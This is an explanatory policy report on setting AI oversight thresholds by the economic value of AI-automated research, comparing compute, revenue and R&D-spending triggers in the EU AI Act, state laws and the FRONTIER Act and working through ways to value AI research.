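# Thresholds for AI oversight based on the economic value of automated research

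## What a threshold does, and the compute and company-size thresholds now in use

Most rules for advanced AI start to apply when a developer uses a set amount of computing power to train a model, or when the company reaches a certain size. Oversight could instead start when research on AI done by AI systems is worth a stated amount of money, or when it speeds up AI progress by a stated factor. Such research includes writing training code, running experiments and building the next model.

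No statute appears to work this way, and neither does any bill announced in the US Congress by late September 2026. Some AI companies have included thresholds for automated research in their own safety policies, which bind nobody else. The nearest federal proposal is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan announced at the end of August. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, the bill would direct a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completed without human review. But participation would be voluntary, and Harrigan's office says the bill would create no new mandates, so a high figure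 would have no legal consequence.

Two other proposals are much stricter and use a different kind of trigger. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban building AI that improves itself until the federal government has safeguards in place, and violators could face criminal prosecution (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Published accounts of the two bills mention neither a monetary value nor a speed-up factor.

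### A measurable stand-in for risk

Nobody can directly measure how likely a model is to contribute to serious harm, so lawmakers choose something measurable that tends to rise with that likelihood. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever is above it. Such rules are common in other areas of regulation. A US business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls outside the enterprise test in federal labour law and is exempt from some record-keeping duties. A bank with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets counts as "systemically important" and faces closer supervision.

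Every threshold of this kind covers some developers whose models are harmless, which wastes their money and the regulator's, and misses some whose models are dangerous. Raising the threshold reduces the first error but increases the second, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both, the regulator needs a better proxy for danger, which is the main reason to consider new quantities such as the value of automated research.

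How much a false alarm matters depends on what the law then requires. Heim and Koessler (2024) conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the cruder the proxy, the cheaper and more reversible the duty should be. A crude proxy can justify requiring a notification or a round of tests, but a costly safeguard needs better evidence. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a threshold, and conducts a thorough study only if it does.

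Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds for AI into four classes. The table's last column shows when a regulator could first know the figure.

| Class | Example for AI | Example from another field | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees, or revenue | Firms with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury logs | At any time, from company records |
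| Cost | Computing power used in training | Plants emitting 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | As an estimate, before training |
| Model | Score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After development |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU platforms with 45 million monthly users face extra duties | After release |

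The report advises choosing the class that fits the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers want to spare start-ups, head count or revenue may work. If they worry about misuse of a particular skill, they should test for that skill. Three practical considerations narrow the choice: how early the quantity becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. On the last point, Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York, which suggests that compliance may be very low when each company decides alone whether the law covers it.

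The value of automated research does not fit neatly into the table. It is measured in dollars, like revenue or training cost, but it describes what models do, which puts it closer to the impact row. Unusually, the impact occurs within the company that develops the model. The company can know the figure only once staff have put the model to work, though that may be well before any release. The figure looks hard for outsiders to check, because the company holds the logs, the payroll and the project records.

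### Compute thresholds in law

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and operations per second to the car's speed.

In Heim and Koessler's worked example, one Nvidia A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would therefore take roughly 53,000 of these chips at full rated speed, and 10^26 would take ten times as many. Real training runs need more chips because they fall short of rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, assuming a low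 rental price and excluding staff and experiments.

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

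In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a general threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and a much lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 to define a frontier model, as does the main federal bill now before the House. California's earlier SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a training cost of $100 million.

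The tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds mattered a good deal at first. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported above the EU threshold, several more estimated to be above it, and none officially reported above the US one. So the EU rule covered the leading models of the time, with some risk of false alarms, while the US order was written for models that did not yet exist. But the compute used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace they would cross the gap in about twenty months.

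Compute became the standard measure for good reasons. It is easy to calculate from a model's design and the amount of training data. Companies estimate it before training because they need to plan their use of tens of thousands of chips, so a duty such as securing the weights can apply while training is still under way. A cloud provider that rents out the chips can verify usage without seeing the code or the data. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. With a given algorithm, using less compute produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower a benchmark score without weakening the model much. And because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms.

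Compute is a poor measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with more capability, and more capability with more risk, but none of these links is tight. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy" and want regulators to use it only as a first filter, then use capability tests to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt.

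Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a compute threshold as a filter, a regulator who wanted to catch dangerous capabilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. It also argues that user numbers and money spent track a model's performance even less well than compute does, and that many of the alternatives can be measured only after release. Its case was strongest for the generation of models it addressed, when the best language models were consistently the ones with the largest training runs.

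*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a post in the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes the sharpest case against compute thresholds. Ball argues that banks want to grow whatever the law does, so a threshold based on their size fits their incentives, whereas compute is a cost that companies try to cut. If regulators keep raising the compute threshold, the rule reaches only the largest firms, which test their models anyway, while smaller firms soon match the same capability with less compute. If regulators leave the threshold alone, they end up supervising much of the industry.

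This argument's claim about incentives is weaker than its claim about smaller firms catching up. Developers had strong reasons to economise on compute over the last decade, yet training compute at the frontier grew fourfold a year, apparently because they spent the savings on bigger models. In support of the second claim, Bommasani and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small developer can build a very influential model.

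### Where the compute count comes under strain

The oldest problem with compute thresholds is that as algorithms improve, the same capability takes less compute. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. Over three years that makes four doublings, or a factor of sixteen. A capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would then take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. The estimate is an average over particular kinds of model, so the exact number is unreliable, but nobody disputes that the compute needed for a given capability is falling.

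There are also reasons for regulators to raise the threshold rather than keep lowering it. Computing gets cheaper (Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of operations per dollar every 2.1 years for the relevant chips), so a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller developers. Experience may also show that models just above the threshold are harmless. Each time the threshold comes up for review, someone has to weigh these reasons against the reasons for lowering it.

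Developers also use compute after the main training run. Fine-tuning, tool use and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. In 2024 they nonetheless advised regulators to count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That advice is now dated, and by mid-2025 Bommasani and colleagues had listed the shift of compute from training to inference (running a finished model) as one reason not to rely on training compute alone. The EU Act counts the compute used for any enhancement before deployment, including generating synthetic training data, and the federal bill counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

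Even the broadest of these counts leaves out inference compute, which may be the largest omission for automated research. Whether a company runs one copy of a model on its research problems or ten thousand, the training compute is the same, but the amount of research is presumably very different. Transformer's article suggests that regulators might count inference compute as well. That would help somewhat, though a count of operations does not distinguish an AI system designing experiments from one answering customers.

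Distillation also makes compute counts less reliable. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model inherits some of the large one's ability without the expense. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) considers a version of Meta's Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning examples from its own larger system. It estimates that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but that the total is closer to $1 billion if all the related research by both companies is included. These estimates are rough and come from advocates of revenue-based thresholds, but even if they are off by a factor of ten, what a threshold counts matters far more than where it is set.

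The last problem is use inside the company. A rule that begins when a developer releases a model leaves out the months in which only the developer's own staff and AI systems have access. Compute thresholds can in principle cover this period, because compute can be counted before release, and the federal bill does cover it in places. But the amount of compute doesn't show what the model is doing inside the company.

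### Revenue and user numbers

Lawmakers have therefore set thresholds based on the company as well as the model. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for large frontier developers, usually reported as those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, including affiliates. Press accounts of New York's amended RAISE Act give the same number. Illinois followed with SB 315, a similar law. When the bill passed the legislature, IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, noted that it differed mainly in requiring independent audits. The first federal draft on the subject, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, also set its threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

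These laws use revenue as a second test. They cover developers that train a model above the compute threshold, and the extent of a developer's obligations then depends on its revenue. This makes sense because audits and written safety frameworks cost money, and a company with half a billion dollars in sales can afford them.

Appenzeller and Perault would go further and use revenue in place of compute or cost. They write for a16z, a venture capital firm with investments in start-ups that such rules might burden, but their technical points deserve attention. When one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another spent $40 million pre-training, it is unclear what the result cost, and the fine-tuner may be unable to find out what the other firm paid. They also estimate that up to 90% of a model's cost comes before the final run, in failed attempts, experiments and data work. Counting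 only the final run can therefore miss most of the cost, while counting everything may put quite small firms over $100 million. Revenue avoids these problems because it comes straight from the company's accounts, and high revenue also shows that the company can afford lawyers.

Proposed revenue thresholds vary widely. Appenzeller and Perault discuss a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion in revenue, which they think would separate small firms from large ones reasonably well, and a Colorado proposal with a threshold of $5 million, which they think would catch many start-ups. The first figure is 20,000 times the second, which suggests that the people proposing them were trying to solve different problems. A $100 billion threshold would protect companies that are small by the standards of competition policy, but as a safety rule it would exempt developers with some of the most capable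 models in the world.

They argue more broadly that obligations should follow market success, because harm comes from use and revenue reflects use. This is plausible for harms that reach people through products, but it fails for a model that a company keeps to itself. A developer could use its best system only to build the next one and record no revenue from it.

Bommasani and colleagues object to company-level measures for a different reason: a generic size threshold can miss the firms that matter and include others that don't. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional standards such as head count, while a huge retailer or manufacturer that is only trying out AI looks large.

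The criteria in Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act also include whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market. A model can meet this test by having at least 10,000 registered business users. Reach is a fair guide to how many people would suffer if a widely used model failed, and Heim and Koessler suggest combining user numbers with training compute to catch the most widely used models. User numbers are available only after deployment, as they note, and are zero for a model used only internally.

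### Research spending

After arguing against compute thresholds, Ball developed an alternative with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes regulating the company as a whole instead of each model separately, and selecting companies by how much they spend on AI research and development. A threshold based on this spending would cover the few firms working at the frontier, whatever mix of training, fine-tuning and inference they use. It would also avoid covering a large retailer because of its ordinary business, which doesn't count toward the threshold.

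The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), now includes a spending threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and it replaces the June draft's single revenue figure with two conditions. A company must meet both, counted together with its affiliates over the preceding 36 months. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties, which accumulate from one tier to the next.

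| Tier | Conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report when deploying a new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | As above, plus revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
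| Very large frontier developer | As above, plus revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessment of its safeguards |

Spread over three years, the lower revenue condition comes to less than $17 million a year. A company able to spend $333 million a year on AI will often meet it, so the spending condition mostly determines which companies the bill covers. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte published a supporter's statement that this lets smaller innovators build new technology without unnecessary red tape. The bill's text sets obligations by compute, revenue and spending, although *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes it as setting them "according to what a system can do".

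The broad definition of spending includes costs paid or incurred for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them. A dollar spent on safety testing therefore brings a company closer to regulation just as a dollar spent on training does, though at these amounts the effect is probably too small to change anyone's behaviour.

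Requiring a company to meet both conditions leaves a more serious gap. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion in three years and used its models to develop better ones would stay in the lowest tier if its revenue were only $40 million. It would have to report critical safety incidents, and the Commerce Secretary could restrict its models in an emergency, but it would not need a safety framework, an audit or a report on catastrophic risk from internal use. Its transparency duty would begin only when it deployed a model. Such a laboratory is close to the case in which automated research would matter most.

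The FRONTIER Act also lets the regulator raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The thresholds would be reviewed at least every two years to determine whether an increase is warranted. This protects small firms as computing gets cheaper and prices rise. But if better algorithms put dangerous capabilities within reach of developers with smaller budgets, Congress would have to pass a law to lower the thresholds.

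LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in mid-September Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. If the bill passes in its present form, it would bar states from imposing their own obligations on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the intended targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the federal revenue thresholds would largely replace theirs.

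Research spending is the company-level measure closest to the activity that an automated-research threshold is about, but it measures inputs, and once AI does the research, a given budget no longer corresponds to a given amount of research. Suppose a developer's AI systems take over work that it used to pay 500 engineers to do, at a tenth of the cost. Its recorded spending falls while its research output stays the same. In practice, the company would more likely put the savings into more computing, and its spending would rise, but a rise could just as well come from higher salaries or more expensive chips.

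A developer's size is good evidence of whether it can afford an audit, but close to useless as evidence of what its AI is doing. Two developers could each have a model above 10^26 operations, $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over three years. At one, people do the research and the model mostly serves customers, while at the other the model designs and runs most of the experiments for its successor. The FRONTIER Act would put both in its top tier and require the same outside assessment of each. The assessors might well discover the difference once they had access to the records, but they would have no reason to expect it from the compute, revenue and spending figures.

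## How to put a money value on research done by AI

A dollar threshold requires a price for research, but research seldom has one. When a company's engineers find a way to train a model with less computing power, the company doesn't sell the discovery. Its value shows up later, if at all, in the profits from products that also depend on many other things.

National statisticians have the same problem, and they value much research at what it cost. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, estimates the value of research and development (R&D) by adding up its production costs, in line with international accounting concepts. The UN Statistics Division expects more consistent use of this sum-of-costs method under the 2025 revision of the international standard, which it thinks may have a significant effect on GDP. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) puts R&D in US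 GDP at $1,029 billion for 2024.

Valuing research at cost works tolerably when a dollar buys about as much research this year as last. AI makes research cheaper, so this condition no longer holds. Thresholds based on research spending have the same weakness. Value added, the usual measure for a business, does not solve the problem. It is the value of what the business produces minus the value of the inputs it buys, so calculating it requires knowing the value of the research, which is unknown.

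Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to choose a substitute for the price. It could be what the company spends on the AI, what it would have cost to have people do the same work, how much more research the company got done, or what the research was worth to society. These measures can differ by a factor of ten or more. For example, suppose a laboratory pays its researchers $1bn a year and spends $9bn on computing. AI that costs another $0.2bn a year doubles each researcher's output, so the researcher uplift is 2. Suppose also that a law requires oversight once AI does research worth $1bn a year.

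### Spending on the AI

The simplest measure is the amount the company spends on AI for its researchers, whether it buys access from another firm or runs its own models. For the hypothetical laboratory, this is $0.2bn, far below the threshold. An auditor can check the figure against invoices and records of computer use without a theory of how research works.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Willison (2026), describing the accompanying chart, puts the median near zero in February and at about $50 in April. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the API prices that outside customers pay. Running the models presumably costs OpenAI less, so a law based on spending would have to specify whether a company counts its own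 AI at list price or at cost. Few other figures on such spending exist. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reviewed the evidence on AI research and found almost no data on what laboratories spend running models for it.

Spending on AI gives a rough minimum for the value of its research, since a company that chooses to buy AI presumably expects to gain at least what it pays. But this minimum also depends on the price of AI. Suppose the price drops by 90% and a laboratory has AI do three times as much work. Its spending would fall from $0.2bn to $0.06bn. If the threshold were $0.1bn, the laboratory would no longer be subject to oversight, even though its research had become more automated.

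The regulator could instead count usage at the old prices, which would give $0.6bn. That requires a price index, and Cunningham and colleagues say that no ready-made index fits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not. New models make an index even harder to build because they have no price from the previous year. Spending also doesn't always fall when AI gets cheaper. OpenAI's median rose about twelvefold between April and late August. Spending can therefore rise or fall while the amount of research done by AI steadily increases.

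### Replacement cost

Replacement cost is what the company would have had to pay people to do the AI's work, calculated as the human hours saved multiplied by hourly pay. Doubling every researcher's output is equivalent to hiring the whole staff a second time, so the laboratory's replacement cost is $1bn, exactly at the threshold. A value-added calculation would subtract the $0.2bn paid for the AI, leaving $0.8bn, which is below the threshold. Legislators would have to specify whether the threshold applies to the gross or the net figure.

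This number has an advantage over spending because it does not fall when AI gets cheaper. Its weakness is that it assumes the laboratory would have paid people to do the same work. When an agent costs a few dollars, researchers give it jobs that nobody would have paid a colleague to do, such as rerunning a test that has already passed nine times. Valuing that rerun at an engineer's hourly rate gives a figure far higher than the laboratory would have paid for it.

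Hours are also hard to count, because an agent's running time alone doesn't show how much human time it saved. OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. If the invented laboratory had the same ratio and counted an agent's hour as a person's, its replacement cost would be $3.1bn instead of $1bn. That figure could be too high or too low, since an agent may spend an hour on a task that a person would finish in ten minutes, or ten minutes on one that would take a person all day.

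Another approach is to price the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or around $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR calls the number very uncertain. The interviews showed that most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed, so counting only the time spent writing the finished improvements would give a much lower figure.

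The value of AI research also depends on which work the AI took over. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and list several well-known researchers who think agents have so far reached only the low-hanging fruit. A replacement-cost estimate counts hours saved on easy improvements at full value, even if progress depends mostly on the hard ones.

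### Contribution to research output

A company doesn't want researcher hours for their own sake, so it makes more sense to estimate how much extra research it got. A simple formula does this:

V = B(u^b − 1)

B is the research budget before the AI, u is the researcher uplift, and b is the elasticity of research output to research labour. For example, if b is 0.1, 1% more labour gives about 0.1% more research, with everything else unchanged.

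The formula comes from a standard economic model in which research output equals L^b × E^(1−b), where L is labour and E is everything else, mainly compute for experiments. AI that multiplies the researchers' work by u multiplies output by u^b. Because doubling both inputs doubles output, the laboratory would have had to multiply its whole budget by u^b to get the same output without AI. V is the additional money this would have taken.

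For the invented laboratory, B is $10bn and u is 2. If b is 0.1, output rises by a factor of 1.072 and V is about $0.7bn, which is below the threshold. If b is 0.3, output rises by a factor of 1.231 and V is about $2.3bn, more than twice the threshold. The two calculations differ only in b, which is an assumption about how research works.

Both values of b are defensible. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company minimises its costs, an input's elasticity equals its share of spending, because the company moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. Researchers account for a tenth of the laboratory's budget, which gives b = 0.1.

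Two pieces of evidence support the higher value. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". Ten to the power of 0.7 is about five, so the guess implies an elasticity of 0.7 for compute and, if doubling both inputs doubles output, 0.3 for labour. An offhand guess in an interview is weak evidence for a number that changes the result by $1.6bn, but the better estimates also have problems.

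Replacement cost and contribution agree for a small uplift if b equals labour's share of spending. The first 1% of uplift is then worth about $10 million to the laboratory on either measure. The two measures diverge as the uplift grows, because total compute stays fixed and each additional researcher-equivalent adds less than the one before. With b at 0.3, the contribution is larger than the replacement cost. This would mean that the laboratory had been short of researchers and would have gained by hiring more at current pay, which is quite possible where few people have the skills.

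The table applies the earlier price drop to all of these measures. This assumes that tripling the amount of AI work also triples its contribution, from the equivalent of adding the existing research staff once over to adding it three times over, so the uplift rises from 2 to 4.

| Measure | At first | After AI's price drops 90% and its use triples |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the AI | $0.2bn | $0.06bn |
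| Replacement cost | $1.0bn | $3.0bn |
| Contribution, b = 0.1 | $0.7bn | $1.5bn |
| Contribution, b = 0.3 | $2.3bn | $5.2bn |

After the change, every measure except spending is above $1bn. A regulator who saw only the laboratory's AI bills would conclude that automation had fallen sharply.

### How bottlenecks lower the contribution

The formula is optimistic in that it holds b constant however large the uplift becomes. Researchers with ten times as many ideas but no more compute will soon have a long queue of untested ones. Inference Magazine argues that AI laboratories already have this problem and that experiments limit their progress more than staff numbers do. OpenAI similarly writes that, as automation proceeds, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and compute may become a tighter limit.

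AI agents can make the shortage worse, because they run on the same kind of chips as experiments. In the example, the $0.2bn for AI was added to the existing budget. If the laboratory took it from the $9bn compute budget instead, the number of experiments would fall by about 2%, and with b at 0.1 the contribution would drop from $0.7bn to $0.5bn.

How far a bottleneck bites depends on how well labour can stand in for compute. Economists describe this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes: careful thought can take the place of many experiments. Below 1, they are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other. The formula above is the special case in which σ equals exactly 1. For any other value the contribution becomes

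V = B[(s·u^r + 1 − s)^(1/r) − 1], with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where s is labour's share of spending, here 0.1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far the companies shifted towards compute as it became much cheaper relative to staff. Using raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead counted the experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

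We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations, guessed some of the salaries, and assumed that compute for research was always a third of compute for training. Their result holds if the true ratio was a different constant, but not if it changed much over the years. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research and instead cites a value of about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing.

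Putting these values into the formula for the invented laboratory gives the following contributions.

| Value of σ | Where it comes from | Uplift of 2 | Uplift of 10 | Unlimited uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | $0.9bn | $5.5bn | No limit |
| 1 | The simple formula, b = 0.1 | $0.7bn | $2.6bn | No limit |
| 0.7 | Epoch AI, from manufacturing | $0.6bn | $1.6bn | $2.8bn |
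| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The values in the first three rows are close together at an uplift of 2, where a regulator could tolerate the uncertainty, but far apart at an uplift of 10. The contribution therefore becomes harder to estimate as automation advances, which is when a regulator would most want to know it.

Laboratories may also find ways around the bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several: predicting large results from small experiments, software that makes each experiment cheaper, methods that rely less on compute, and improvements that need no experiments. It also warns that existing estimates of the returns to research effort come from years when compute was growing fast. Some of the gains attributed to researchers in these estimates may have been possible only because of the additional compute.

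### Jones's model of machine intelligence in research

So far AI has appeared only as something that makes researchers more productive. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, goes into more detail by dividing research into tasks, some done by machines and others by people. A laboratory gives a task to a machine when the machine produces more per dollar than a person would, and then divides its budget among the tasks to make as much progress as possible.

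Progress in the model is a kind of average of the output at each task, and a number called θ sets the kind. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so brilliant work on one task makes up for poor work on another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the weakest results. An earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1, or a σ of 0.5 in the notation of the last table.

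When machines get slightly better at the tasks they already do, progress rises in proportion to their share of research spending. If that share is a third, a 1% improvement in the machines gives a third of 1% more progress. The gain from large improvements is capped. With θ at −1, machines that became infinitely good at their present tasks would speed up progress by a factor of 1/(1 − s)², where s now stands for the machines' share of research spending. The cap is 2.25 when s is a third. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators does the rest, the cap is 1.44.

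Automating more tasks has a much larger effect. If machines were infinitely good at the tasks they do, progress could be at most 4 times as fast once they took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, and up to 225 times as fast once they took over 90%. However good the machines are, a tenfold speed-up requires them to take over about half of the human tasks. Jones expects far more room for acceleration in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is mental, than in drug development or particle physics.

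Progress in the model also rises in proportion to the budget, so a 4% speed-up is worth 4% of the budget. The invented laboratory spends about 2% of its total budget on AI. However much the AI improved at its current tasks, the further gain could not exceed about 4%, or $0.4bn a year. A larger gain would require giving AI new tasks.

Jones's model also explains why spending is a poor guide to the value of AI's work. When θ is below zero and machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, their share of the budget shrinks, because the laboratory needs less money to get enough of those tasks done and spends the savings on whatever limits its progress. Low spending on AI can therefore mean either that AI does very little or that it does its part very cheaply.

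The model has several limitations. The ceilings describe the immediate jump in the pace of research, and later gains may be smaller if ideas get harder to find. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ from teams of people, not machines. AI research also produces better machines, which can then take on more tasks, but Jones takes the machines' abilities as given.

### Value to society

Research also benefits people who did not pay for it. Competitors copy a training method, customers get better products for the same price, and other laboratories build on published results. A measure of value to society would add these gains together and subtract the harms. In Jones's framework, one would value each unit of progress, for example by the additional output or years of healthy life it produces, and compare the total with the cost of the research.

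The gains to others can be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users gain substantially more from chatbots than the companies earn. If outsiders gain $2 for every $1 that the invented laboratory gains, its $0.7bn contribution becomes $2.2bn and its $2.3bn becomes $6.9bn, both above the threshold. But the $2 is made up, and nobody would know the right number for a real laboratory for years.

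Even with perfect information, value to society would be an odd trigger for oversight because it would be highest for research that did the most good. A discovery that made models both cheaper and more dangerous might have a low or negative value, and the laboratory would then stay below the threshold because of the harm that the law was meant to prevent.

### Amazon's upgrade as a test

Amazon used its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to move its own applications to a newer version of the Java programming language. In 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that this had saved "the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years of work" and provided an estimated $260 million in annualised efficiency gains. RAND, a policy research institute, quotes the two figures side by side as savings from AI tools. A reader might well treat them as a valuation of the work, divide the second by the first, and conclude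 that a developer-year is worth about $58,000.

The developer-years figure measures labour that Amazon avoided once, while the $260 million measures a saving on machines that recurs every year. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone* explains how Amazon calculated both. For the developer-years, Amazon counted the software dependencies it had migrated, each of which typically takes a developer a day or more by hand. For the $260 million, it counted the servers it could switch off because programs run faster on Java 17. Jassy's post, as quoted in *Andy Jassy on using generative AI in software development at Amazon*, also presents the money as a benefit beyond the effort saved.

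Amazon's developer-years figure is at least consistent with its other numbers. Jassy said one upgrade typically took 50 developer-days, and AWS reports tens of thousands of upgraded applications. Twenty thousand upgrades at 50 days each come to a million working days, or about 4,500 developer-years.

Replacement cost depends on developers' pay, which Amazon did not state. At $150,000 a year for each developer, it is $0.68bn. At METR's $150 an hour, or roughly $300,000 a year, it is $1.35bn. Both pay figures are reasonable guesses, so the work could fall on either side of a $1bn threshold. Neither AWS nor Jassy says how much it cost to run the AI, so the spending measure cannot be calculated.

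The AI's contribution depends on what Amazon would have done without it. If developers would have upgraded everything by hand, the AI saved their labour, but Amazon would have made the server savings anyway, only later. If Amazon would have kept the old versions because upgrading was too expensive, the AI produced the $260 million a year in server savings but saved no labour, since nobody would have done the work. Amazon therefore can't count both the developer time and the server savings in full for the same application. Each case probably applies to some of the applications, but the published figures don't show how many. The value to society would also include better security for Amazon's customers, which Jassy mentions without estimating its value in money.

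All of this work was maintenance, not research on AI. Maintenance is easier to value than research because a finished upgrade looks the same whether a person or an AI did it, but the estimates still range from $0.26bn a year to a single saving of $1.35bn.

### Does it matter if most of AI's value lies elsewhere?

Epoch AI argues that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work of this kind. It cites official US statistics showing that output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About 0.8 percentage points of this came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. Privately funded R&D accounted for only 0.2 points, which Epoch AI doubles to 0.4 to include publicly funded research. On this estimate, R&D explains about half of the growth in total factor productivity but only a fifth of the growth in output per hour.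 More machinery and buildings per worker explain about half of the growth in output per hour.

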